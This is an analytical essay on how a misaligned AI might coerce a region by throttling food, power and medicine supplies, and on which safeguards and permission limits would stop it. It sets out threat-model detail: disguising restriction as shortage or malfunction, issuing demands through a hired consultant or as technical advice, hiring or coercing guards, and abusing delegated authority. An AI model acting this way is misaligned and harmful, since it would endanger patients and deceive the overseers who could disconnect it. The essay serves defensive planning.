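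Humanoid robots get more attention because in principle they could do any of these jobs. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that a rival firm, IDC, credited China with more than 19,000 in the first half of the year, or 77.9% of the world total. That implies at least 24,000 worldwide, somewhat more than Counterpoint's first-half count of about 22,000.

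Few humanoid robots work in supply chains. Of those shipped in the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and only 5% to warehousing and logistics, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). That 5% is about 1,100 machines worldwide. The robotics federation adds that most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. A robot steered this way doesn't replace a worker, and it stops when somebody cuts its network link.

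By comparison, farming and food accounted for about 22 million American jobs in the early 2020s, roughly a tenth of all employment. More than half were in restaurants and other food service. At the same ratio, the invented region would have about 65,000 farming and food workers.

### Food, electricity and medicine in the region

Operators have more fallback options in food than in any other sector. Suppose the region's million people eat 1,500 tonnes a day, so that 60% is 900 tonnes. If one person with a pallet truck can move 6 tonnes per shift, the distributor needs 150 people and 45 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each. (These numbers are invented, but they should be about the right size.) A distributor that had used automation to cut its staff to 30 could move only 180 tonnes, or 12% of normal. It would need another 120 people, in a region with tens of thousands of cooks, shelf-stackers and kitchen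 porters, most of whom would have good reason to help.

A shortage of workers wouldn't protect the AI for long, though difficulty getting into the buildings might. The stoppage at Albert Heijn's distribution centres suggests that parts of the food supply are already close to stranded when the software fails. Lorries built without a cab would be another problem, although farmers, builders and the army have lorries too, and some food can go straight from farms to shops. Today the food sector as a whole belongs with directed labour, but a growing number of highly automated centres would do much worse. Because fresh food runs out within days, even a short delay in getting into a building would do harm.

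Electricity is almost the opposite of food, because machines have always moved it and few people are involved. The United States has roughly 120,000 people who install and repair power lines, compared with the 22 million who work in food. But restoring supply doesn't take many people. Suppose the AI cuts off 60 substations, and the utility has five crews that can each visit four substations per shift, close the switches by hand and disable the remote control. They would restore all 60 in three shifts, or one day.

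If the utility had removed the hand-operated switches from half of the substations to save money, those thirty would stay dead however many crews it hired, because workers could not switch them on by hand. Keeping the grid stable afterwards is also harder than switching it on. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, and without the usual software, people have to manage that by telephone and by cutting off some customers in turn.

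Most utilities probably have overridable machines, the level at which operators do quite well. Planners should worry about how quickly a utility could move from that level to stranded supplies. A utility can become helpless in a single round of upgrades that everybody regards as routine, whereas a food distributor becomes helpless slowly, as its workers leave.

Medicine takes up very little space, which makes it much easier for operators to work around throttling. If 10,000 people in the region use insulin and each needs one box of pens a month, the wholesaler has to deliver about 330 boxes a day, which would fit in one refrigerated van. If the main store were inaccessible, the manufacturer could send insulin to a rented cold room, which a handful of people could run for months. Insulin is therefore a poor target for an AI that wants a lasting shortage, even though a threat to the supply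 would frighten people.

The thousands of less common medicines are harder to replace. Each has few patients, and nobody could set up a separate emergency route for every one. If they were all in a dense automated store, patients who take an unusual epilepsy drug or a transplant medicine that only one wholesaler stocks would suffer longest. Medicine is thus at two levels at once, because pharmacies mostly rely on people while a highly automated central store could leave its stock out of reach. Some pharmacies may not rely on people for much longer. 杨 reports that Galbot, a Chinese company that shipped over 1,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies.

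### Machines that keep people out

Locks would not keep people out for long. Firefighters routinely get through locked doors, and a steel door that takes a contractor two hours to cut open adds two hours to the repair. Nobody can safely walk among moving cranes, but they stop when somebody cuts their power. To keep determined people out of a building for three months, the AI would need machines that can move around, recharge, replace one another and hold off the police. Those machines would be something like an army, which would be a bigger problem for the region than disrupted medicine deliveries.

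In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose robots carry more risk than specialised ones because a hijacker can do more with them. For example, a humanoid that normally picks boxes could be used to guard a warehouse door, while a crane can't leave its rails. They worry especially about robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI. A single software update might put millions of these robots under an enemy's control.

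The paper is mainly about attacks rather than shortages, and most of its attackers are people or states, though it does include a misaligned AI. One of its points applies directly to the region. After a large attack, people trained to repair infrastructure might be scarce because robots had taken over much of their work. Repairs would then take longer, which is what the AI would need.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest remedies such as letting robots take updates only over a wired connection while parked and giving authorised people a secure channel for taking control. They also suggest requiring a safe-shutdown mode in which a robot first avoids people, then avoids critical infrastructure, then goes somewhere harmless to wait. They want designers to leave out any capability a job doesn't need. They admit that most bans would have an economic cost and that inspectors would struggle to check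 so many machines.

Some of these remedies would help more than others against throttling. Rules that stop outsiders from hijacking a robot do little when the hostile AI is the robot's proper controller, as it is in the region. Safe shutdown would clear machines from a doorway, but a crane that has shut down can't fetch insulin. The channel for human control is much more useful, provided that the wholesaler's own staff hold it and that it works without the AI's software. Leaving out unnecessary abilities would also help a lot, because a company could then automate its warehouse completely without giving the AI any means of keeping people out.

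It would also be hard to tell which machines are hostile. In RAND's exercises on a robot insurgency, which Smith and colleagues describe, the AI had influence over robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. Participants noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. A regional government would presumably depend on its three companies in the same way.

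### Would the AI have to be self-sufficient?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls AI systems self-sufficient if they would keep producing more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition requires AI to have taken over the necessary work in practice, so an AI that could run power stations isn't self-sufficient while people still run them. In an early 2026 post, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

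In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee accepts the definition but puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because of their software, which is improving quickly. Lee doubts that their bodies are good enough either. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors and can heal, and a human body works for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would never pay for itself. Six years earlier, he had visited Starship, which makes small delivery robots that drive along pavements, and expected to see them everywhere soon. The robots worked well and the company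 grew, but they still aren't everywhere.

Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agreed that a robot body was good enough, it would be right to extrapolate a steady doubling of production. He said that manufacturing costs would follow a predictable curve but reliability might not. If 2,200 humanoids a year go into warehouses now and that number doubles annually, it will pass a million a year in about nine years. If it quadruples annually, as total humanoid shipments roughly did in the year to mid-2026, it will take between four and five years. Both estimates are of little use if the robots keep breaking down.

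They also disagree about the chip industry's unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if all the industry's workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories from textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI on those jobs because automating them would be profitable, and expects future systems to be better at working things out by trial and error.

The part of the debate closest to throttling concerns a weaker milestone. Cotra imagines a small number of people keeping an AI population going by doing unskilled physical work, with cameras on their heads and the AI's instructions in their earpieces. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but they disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, but thinks that thousands might be enough at this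 milestone, working alongside millions of robots. Lee first guesses tens of millions, and later says he doesn't know whether it is millions or hundreds of millions. He expects the number to be large because the work is spread across so many places. If a machine can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%, and the same goes for every telephone pole and crawl space.

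Lee's argument is persuasive about the whole world economy, and the jobs he lists are expensive to automate. But it is much less reassuring about throttling than about extinction. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. At the wholesaler, where shipping everything by hand would take about 67 pickers, automating 95% of the work leaves three. The AI can't run the warehouse without those three, so it is far from self-sufficient. Yet if they disconnect it and pick by hand, they ship 450 lines a day, less than 5% of normal.

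The three workers could still refuse to clear jams or replace worn parts. The machines would then gradually stop, and the AI could no longer reward the towns that obeyed it. That is a real threat, but carrying it out would also cut off everyone still getting medicine. A self-sufficient AI would not face this threat, but it would gain no new way to stop a town from buying insulin elsewhere and delivering it by bicycle. To do that, it would still need machines to physically block deliveries, or a region where nobody remembered how to run a supply chain.

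RAND's work on extinction points in a similar direction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and found that killing everyone would be immensely hard but not impossible. They concluded that an AI would need all four of the following:

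- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

An AI that throttles supplies could do without most of this. Its goal would be obedience from a region, which is much less extreme than extinction, and it could leave alive all the people who maintain it. It may need to hide its actions, but only if its machines are too weak to withstand open refusal. The only requirement that fully remains is control of physical systems, and that control need only cover the region's warehouses and substations. Vermeer's team was reassured by how numerous, adaptable and scattered people are. Those traits are a good reason to think the species would survive, but they don't help a patient whose medicine is in a warehouse the AI controls.

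### Hiring or coercing people instead

One objection is that an AI could use people where it lacks robots. It could pay people to guard warehouses, or threaten to cut off their families' supplies. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's study, suggests that an AI in control could order one part of the population to kill another. Cotra says that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes very important.

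The objection is stronger for throttling than for takeover because throttling requires far fewer people. Keeping ten guards on duty around the clock takes about forty people, and feeding them would use very little of the AI's resources. People can also physically keep others away from supplies without advanced technology. In Somalia in the early 1990s, militias with rifles and pickup trucks stole large amounts of food aid and kept it from starving people.

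But Somalia had no working government, and the militias had clan loyalties that an AI would struggle to inspire. The Existential Risk Observatory's scenario likewise starts after the AI has won control. If an AI were still throttling supplies to gain control, its guards would face the police, and some of the guards would have family or friends in the towns that had run out of insulin.

The guards can also change their minds. Suppose each of the forty has a 1% chance in any week of walking out, letting a van through or telling the police how the AI pays them. Over twelve weeks, the chance that none of them does any of these is 0.99 to the power of 480, or less than 1%. This assumes their decisions are independent, which they wouldn't be. Guards who see a colleague leave safely are more likely to follow, and guards who see the AI punish a defector's family may be less likely to. The AI might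 also lose only a vanload of medicine from one defection. Still, the AI would have to keep watching forty people for as long as the restriction lasted, and disconnecting its systems would take away many of its ways of watching them.

The guards also need food, heating, fuel and prescriptions, which come through the same drivers, line workers and pharmacists whom the AI is trying to coerce. Operators who control any part of that supply can refuse it to the guards, or offer them a better deal. The AI could keep a private stockpile, but it would need people it trusted to look after that too.

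Forty guards who believed they worked for an ordinary security firm would be a much harder problem, because they would have no reason to defect until somebody convinced them that the people they were turning away were telling the truth.

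## Could an AI restrict supplies with lawful authority?

An AI would struggle to keep forty guards loyal, but it wouldn't need guards if the wholesaler's staff believed they had no right to move the stock. Suppose the region's health ministry has approved the AI's method of sharing out scarce medicines, and the wholesaler's licence obliges it to follow the result. The AI then allocates a town 30% of its usual insulin. The dispatcher has enough insulin in stock to send more, and a van to carry it. But doing so would break company policy and put the licence at risk, and for all she knows it would leave another town short next week. So she reports the problem to her manager and sends 30%.

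A dispatcher is usually right to be cautious about overriding the allocation. She can see one town's shortage more easily than everyone else's, and rules against overrides stop her colleagues from favouring their friends. A misaligned AI with delegated authority would benefit from all these good reasons for obeying the system.

Delegated authority delays the start of deliveries by hand but doesn't reduce how much people could deliver. In the earlier example, serious harm begins below 60% of normal supply. A town that gets 30% must draw another 30% from its stock each day, so a stock equal to ten days of normal supply lasts about 33 days. The AI's authority leads to serious harm only if everyone who could overrule it holds back for longer than that. In the cases below, people took between two days and more than three years to reverse officially backed restrictions.

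### Decisions that software already makes

Most of the automatic allocation decisions that companies and governments have publicly described come from fixed formulas and optimisation programs. Few of these programs could have goals of their own. But a company can replace one with a far more capable AI without changing the rules that require staff to follow its output.

| Supply | What software decides | Where people still decide | What an override can cost |
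|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket stock | Routine orders for each shop | Product ranges, promotions, supplier contracts, unusual orders | Usually an awkward talk with head office |
| Electricity | How much each power station generates, often every five minutes; emergency relays also cut customers off automatically | Control-room staff can override the program and order planned blackouts | Fines for a generator that ignores instructions without a good reason, such as safety |
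| Medicines | Reorders, and caps on how much of some drugs a pharmacy can buy | Compliance staff review blocked orders | Breach of a licence or legal settlement |
| Public benefits | Data matching, fraud scores, sometimes the amount paid | Officials handle many refusals and appeals | Discipline for the official |

In the 2010s, the British supermarket Morrisons handed routine ordering to Blue Yonder's software, which made about 13 million ordering decisions a day. Checking one day's decisions at ten seconds each would take about 4,500 people a full shift. Managers can therefore approve the rules and look at exceptions, but not approve each order.

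American medicine wholesalers have much less room to override their software. Under a settlement of opioid lawsuits that took effect in 2022, the three largest must cap each pharmacy's purchases of controlled drugs and stop suspicious orders. Some pharmacists soon complained that deliveries of painkillers and of medicines for anxiety or attention disorders stopped without warning. A warehouse manager who sent a blocked order out of sympathy for patients would put the company in breach of its settlement with dozens of states. The caps exist for a good reason, but they also show that software can withhold medicine from particular places with legal backing.

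Some laws require a human decision. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In January 2026, Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments, but a clinician has to make any refusal. The EU's AI Act classes AI that decides on public benefits as high-risk, along with safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, people must be able to override or stop those systems. The high-risk list doesn't include food distribution or medicine wholesaling, so two of the region's three companies might not have to meet this requirement.

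Requiring a person's signature may also add very little scrutiny. Doctors at the American insurer Cigna signed off on more than 300,000 payment refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records that journalists obtained. Cigna disputed the journalists' account of the process.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. In 2016, the state of Jharkhand began using machines in the shops to check customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, the national identity database. Officials wanted to stop shopkeepers from claiming grain for customers who didn't exist or hadn't come.

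*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports an unusually large randomised experiment on the change. The researchers randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the machines first and left the other 45 for comparison. About 15 million people in these sub-districts received rations, and the researchers surveyed nearly 4,000 households.

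The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce corruption. The average household received about as much grain as before, but households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less. In July 2017, the state used the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should have left, and cut the shop's next delivery by that amount. Less grain went missing after that, but households also received less. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million people who were entitled to rations lost access to them.

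The economist Jean Drèze and several colleagues objected in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published in Ideas for India, that summaries of the study wrongly suggested experimental evidence of a fall in corruption. Their objection is fair, since the researchers randomised the fingerprint checks but not the later cuts to deliveries. This matters a good deal for anti-corruption policy but less for throttling, because neither side doubts that entitled people lost food.

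The cuts to deliveries also discouraged shopkeepers from helping customers whose worn fingertips the machine couldn't read, without anyone having to guard the grain. If a shopkeeper gave grain to a customer he had known for years but didn't record the sale through an approved exception, the records would show that he still had it, and his next delivery would shrink.

Excluded households that had given up coming to the shop left no transaction records, so the researchers found them by visiting homes. In a related survey, they traced ration cards that officials had cancelled and found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households. In September 2017, an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after officials cancelled her family's card, which wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi had starved, while officials blamed malaria. The next month, the central government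 told states not to remove eligible households for lacking an Aadhaar number. Jharkhand also suspended the cuts to shops' deliveries after a few months of complaints.

Other governments have been slower. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how much home care disabled people needed. The algorithm cut one woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurses who assessed patients could no longer change the result. Lawyers found errors in how the program handled some conditions, and a judge struck down the state's rule in 2018. Australia's "robodebt" system, which also began in 2016, wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money to the benefits agency. The government took more than three years to concede that the method was unlawful.

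The delays are more worrying because no hostile AI was involved and every official could have stopped the software without resistance. The people who lost out were mostly poor and scattered, and many assumed they were the only ones affected. By contrast, when a formula at Stanford's hospitals gave junior doctors only seven of the first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine in December 2020, they protested in the building and managers apologised the same day. An AI that wanted to keep its authority would do better to restrict supplies to people like Jharkhand's villagers than to people like Stanford's doctors, but it would gain less leverage because those in power find the villagers easier to ignore.

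### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

A supplier can also cut off a customer because it believes the law requires it. On 18 July 2025, the European Union placed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13%. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara's staff lost Outlook and Teams and turned to Rediff, an Indian provider. Nayara also lost access to some of its own data. Nayara is a large company, with about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

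Nayara complained that Microsoft was acting only on its own reading of European sanctions, and petitioned the Delhi High Court for breach of contract. The court issued a notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, although it said the court had disposed of the case in its favour. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had the right to cut off a customer.

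The quick reversal is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. Nayara knew who had cut it off and why, it could afford good lawyers, and Microsoft had a business in India to protect. The company hosting a misaligned AI would take a court's notice seriously, even though the AI itself might not.

Losing its software probably had little effect on Nayara's fuel output. The refinery did cut back, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The shipowners had working ships and a customer with fuel to move, but their reluctance to deal with a sanctioned company held up more fuel than the loss of Microsoft's services did. Delegated authority would work best for an AI in the same way, when people who could deliver decide that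 it's safer not to.

### The British fuel protests

People may go along with a restriction that has no legal basis if they sympathise with it. On 7 September 2000, around 200 farmers and lorry operators angry about fuel tax met at a livestock market in North Wales, then drove to the Stanlow oil refinery. Protests spread to refineries and depots across Britain within days. The protesters throttled supplies selectively, agreeing to let the emergency services have fuel.

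Doherty, Paterson and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Fuel Protests* that very few of the protesters physically blocked anything for long. At Stanlow, they moved their tractors and lorries after six hours. Deliveries stopped mainly because tanker drivers were reluctant to drive past the pickets. The oil companies' haulage contracts routinely included penalties for failed deliveries, but the companies didn't invoke them, and some let the protesters use their canteens and toilets. Lower fuel tax would have helped the companies sell more petrol. The police saw the protesters as ordinary people with a grievance and made only two arrests in September. Fear also played a part, since oil companies and unions reported 183 cases of intimidation.

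By the last night of the Stanlow protest, an estimated 90% of petrol stations had run out of fuel and the National Health Service was on red alert, according to The Independent. Panic buying caused much of the shortage. The disruption had gone far beyond what the protesters expected, and newspapers that had supported them were calling for them to stop. At Grangemouth in Scotland, union officials spent five hours persuading drivers to return to work and promised them convoys with two or three drivers in each cab. A collapse in public support can't explain why the protests ended that week. Ipsos' *Petrol Crisis Poll* (2000) found that 82% of people surveyed on 14 and 15 September thought the blockaders had been right to act.

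The protesters gave the government 60 days to cut fuel tax. As the deadline approached in November, a poll found that 70% of people still thought the September action had been right and 56% said they would support new blockades. About half the country still supported them after the government made some concessions, according to Ipsos' *Petrol, Pensions and Party Advantage*. The second protest failed anyway. "We were caught napping once," a cabinet minister told The Independent (2000), and this time ministers had threatened to use the army and to take away the licences of lorry drivers who blocked traffic. The police controlled the convoy's route and speed, the concessions satisfied some lorry operators, and the organisers had fallen out with one another.

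The public supported the protesters both times, so public opinion seems to have mattered less than whether the authorities were prepared and the protesters were united. Protesters in Ireland similarly obstructed fuel depots and a refinery in April 2026. Most of the blockades were gone within a week, although the government also announced €505 million of support. A group with weak authority can still win a concession if it causes harm quickly enough.

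An AI would find it hard to copy the September protesters. Their demand was popular before the protests began, and drivers saw them as people like themselves. An AI could pick a popular demand, such as cheaper electricity, but it would have to want something that people already wanted. It might last longer, though, because the protesters stopped partly out of alarm at the harm they were causing, and a misaligned AI might feel no such alarm.

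### Handing over control willingly

The authority discussed so far has been narrow and fairly easy to identify, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could become very broad without any AI seeking power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on people's work. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can enforce a harsh rule leniently. As AI replaces these people, those checks weaken even if the constitution stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less and tend to listen to them less.

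In their account, competition drives the change. A company that insists on human oversight will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from other countries. The law could also become too complicated for people to use without AI. In the region, the last stage would be a wholesaler with no dispatcher, where the allocation rules might be identical but no person would be present at the van to feel uneasy.

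*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, starts from a similar observation. People most want to use the most capable AI, so a dangerous system would probably already be running much of the economy. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly, trades far more often and makes more money.

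Taking back control then looks like a loss. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI and used to save 100 without it, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths a week. MIRI's essay also notes that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered switching off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. After an outcry over the danger and lost production, the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

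These arguments are convincing about how an AI would get its authority. Companies already follow ordering software because it works, even though nobody could check it line by line. The arguments are weaker on whether an AI could keep that authority after abusing it. The hospital keeps its AI because the AI saves lives, and an AI that withholds insulin no longer does that for the people who need it. But the well-supplied four-fifths of the region would still have a reason to keep the system, so the argument doesn't fail entirely.

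MIRI's examples of failed coordination also involve whole countries, whereas the wholesaler's board can take its own software offline without agreement from Russia or China. The region's companies face less competitive pressure than trading firms because each is the only supplier. A regulator could therefore require the wholesaler to keep its dispatchers without causing it to lose customers to a rival, though the owners would still object to the wages.

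### Taking the authority back

People can withdraw authority once they see harm, which is the natural reply to both papers. Owners can act fastest, since a board can meet the same afternoon. Courts can act within days if somebody brings them a clear case, as Nayara did. Voters are slow, but politicians who fear losing votes may act before an election. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, after tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Families had been complaining for years by then.

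The northern town's stock would last 33 days. A reversal as quick as Microsoft's would come well before it ran out, but one as slow as Jharkhand's would come after months of serious harm. The speed of reversal depended mostly on whether the people cut off could show who had done it and get somebody powerful to listen. If operators mistook the restriction for an ordinary shortage, they would not know there was a decision for a court or board to reverse.

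Kulveit and colleagues would answer that courts, elections and owners all become weaker checks on AI as it takes over the work they depend on. For example, a judge who relies on the AI to summarise the evidence is a poor check on that AI. This is a serious worry about a future in which AI has replaced most officials, but people in the region still hold all of these jobs.

The AI therefore needs little legitimacy while its allocation looks like policy, and it can do without the approval of most of the public. It does need the few dozen people who can disconnect it or load a van with supplies to believe that acting would get them into trouble, and their bosses, the regulator and the police not to tell them otherwise. That belief can be wrong, as long as nobody with authority corrects it for about a month.

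The AI would lose most of the advantage of lawful authority if it made an open demand. The ministry gave it the right to share out scarce insulin, and no reasonable lawyer would read that as a right to withhold insulin until the government signs over a data centre. A dispatcher who had been afraid to send a van in case she lost her job might now worry that refusing would get her fired. Her manager could cancel the AI's authority by telephone. Some people would hesitate for a day or two, but they seem unlikely to keep obeying the allocation rules for weeks after the AI had announced that it was violating the rules' purpose.

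The exception is a government that gives in. If ministers accepted the AI's demand to spare the well-supplied majority, they might order operators to leave it connected, and anyone who disconnected it would be breaking the law again. Denmark's government gave in to a German ultimatum within hours of the invasion in April 1940, and its ministers went on governing until August 1943, when they refused further demands. But Germany had an army in the country. Ministers facing an AI whose only weapon is the supply network would do better to have it disconnected, provided that operators can deliver enough by hand.

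### Limits on permissions

If an AI could misuse lawful authority, the obvious remedy is to delegate less of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, a long-standing computer security rule called least privilege. They also suggest asking whether the system needs each of its "affordances", or ways of affecting the world, such as a connection to a crane. Operators can apply this approach without knowing the AI's goals. For example, an AI that plans medicine deliveries needs to read stock records and propose routes, but it doesn't need the power to cut a town's insulin supply by 70% without anyone's approval.

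How well a limit protects a town depends on the baseline it is measured from. Suppose the AI may cut a town's deliveries by up to 10% a week without approval. If each week's limit is measured from the previous week's deliveries, five full cuts in a row leave the town with 59% of its normal deliveries (0.9⁵), which is below the minimum need. If the limit is measured from a fixed baseline, such as last year's average, deliveries can't fall below 90% of that baseline unless a person agrees. The fixed version sacrifices almost no value in ordinary weeks, so managers have little reason to evade it. That partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, who expect limits on AI to be stopgaps because companies will evade any that sacrifice too much value.

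Approval also has to involve real review. A manager who has to approve every order will soon be spending 1.2 seconds on each, whereas one who sees only large cuts might have three a day and could telephone the pharmacies before deciding.

A second kind of rule would protect the dispatcher. The licence could let her send extra medicine to any town that reports a shortage, without penalty, as long as she records each shipment and explains it afterwards. To raise a town from 30% to 60% of its normal supply for a month, she would need an allowance of nine days' normal supply. Some dispatchers would misuse this allowance, and the wholesaler would have to audit them, but a dispatcher could act on the first morning of a shortage without waiting for a manager, a ministry or a judge.

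Stix and colleagues warn that a very capable AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. A shortage would make this easier, because an offer to distribute scarce medicine faster if people stopped checking the AI's decisions would sound helpful. The wholesaler could require a week's wait and the regulator's consent before any increase in the AI's authority, while letting any manager reduce it immediately. It would also have to enforce these limits with software, locks or switches that the AI doesn't maintain, because permissions that the AI can edit don't restrict it.

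## Could restriction pass for shortage or malfunction?

An AI that restricts supplies under official rules relies on people obeying a decision they know about. According to the deception reply, operators might leave the AI connected because they don't know anyone has decided to restrict supplies, and think instead that a manufacturer has run short, a forecast was wrong or a crane has broken.

Disguising the restriction conflicts with using it for coercion, which works only if the victims know what the coercer wants. If the AI tells the regional government that it will restore insulin supplies once it gets its second data centre, it reveals that it caused the shortage, and the wholesaler can disconnect it from the network that afternoon. If the AI keeps quiet, the northern towns suffer without knowing that they could end the shortage by giving in.

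A hidden restriction can still run down stocks before the AI makes an open demand. Suppose the AI delivers only 95% of the medicine the region uses, and pharmacies make up the difference from a ten-day stock. After 100 days, half of that stock is gone. In the earlier example with a manual ceiling of 50%, a full stock lasts until about day 85 after disconnection, but a half-empty one lasts only until about day 35. This is probably the best use of secrecy for an AI that wants leverage, but the AI has to explain the shrinking stock for more than three months.

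### Demands that don't look like demands

The AI could make its demand through a person, such as a consultant hired by email. He might tell ministers that deliveries to the north would improve if they approved the data centre. Ministers would suspect corruption long before they suspected the delivery software. But they would take him seriously only if he could show that he influenced the deliveries, perhaps by predicting the day the vans would return. A correct prediction would be good evidence that somebody was controlling the shortage, and the police could ask the consultant who was paying him.

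If the AI privately threatened a single minister, she could give in without drawing attention. But she could also phone the wholesaler, and the AI could not take back what it had told her.

A demand is harder to recognise when it is presented as technical advice. The AI could report that its delivery plans are poor because it lacks computing power, recommend a second data centre, and improve deliveries once the government had approved the centre. Ministers would have complied without knowing that the AI would have kept deliveries poor if they had refused.

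People follow this sort of steering in small matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search placement. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of people detected the steering. Ministers would examine a data centre more carefully than most people examine an e-book, and they could ask another company how much computing it takes to plan the region's deliveries. Advice also works only for demands that might plausibly cure a shortage, such as more computers, more authority or fewer manual checks, and not for demands like releasing a prisoner.

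The AI could also say nothing and let people learn from experience, by serving towns well when their officials cooperated and badly when they didn't. But if officials can see the pattern clearly enough to change their behaviour, an auditor with the delivery records can probably see it too.

### Stuxnet, California and the Polish trains

The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. An early version was in circulation by November 2007, but nobody publicly identified the malware until June 2010, so the deception may have lasted two and a half years or more.

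Ordinary breakdown made a good cover story because the centrifuges were an old and unreliable design. The New York Times later reported that the Iranians suspected bad parts or bad engineering, and eventually trusted their instruments so little that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Around the end of 2009, international inspectors counting the machines saw that Iran was replacing about 1,000 of roughly 9,000, but they could not tell the cause from the count. The malware had spread to computers elsewhere, and a security company in Belarus discovered it while investigating a customer's computer that kept restarting. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from very little to about two years.

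California's electricity crisis lasted from about May 2000 to June 2001. Wholesale prices rose to roughly ten times their level of a year earlier, and the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts on several days. Sellers had a credible explanation for the shortage, because a drought had reduced hydroelectric output, natural gas was expensive, and old power stations needed repairs. But some companies also kept working plants idle to push up prices. Reliant Energy did this for two days in June 2000 and later agreed to pay almost $14 million. In January 2001, an Enron trader asked a power station in Las Vegas to come up with a reason to shut down, and it went offline the next day, while northern California was having blackouts.

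Economists became suspicious when they compared prices with the cost of generating electricity. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated that 59% of the increase in wholesale spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000 came from market power, meaning sellers' ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. Such an estimate doesn't show which sellers withheld electricity or how much. Better evidence came from Enron's internal memos, which federal regulators published in May 2002, and from recordings of its traders' telephone calls, released in 2004 and 2005. Federal price limits had already helped to end the crisis in June 2001, after the state's largest utility filed for bankruptcy. Energy companies later paid billions of dollars in settlements, and several Enron traders pleaded guilty to crimes.

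In 2022, Newag's Impuls trains in Poland failed to start after SPS, an independent workshop, had serviced them. With more than half of the trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacements, according to RAILTARGET. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but 20,000 pages of production documentation didn't mention one. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand zloty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security specialists. They unlocked the trains during a two-month analysis, and the railway was running them again in August, as Railway Supply reports. The findings became public in December 2023.

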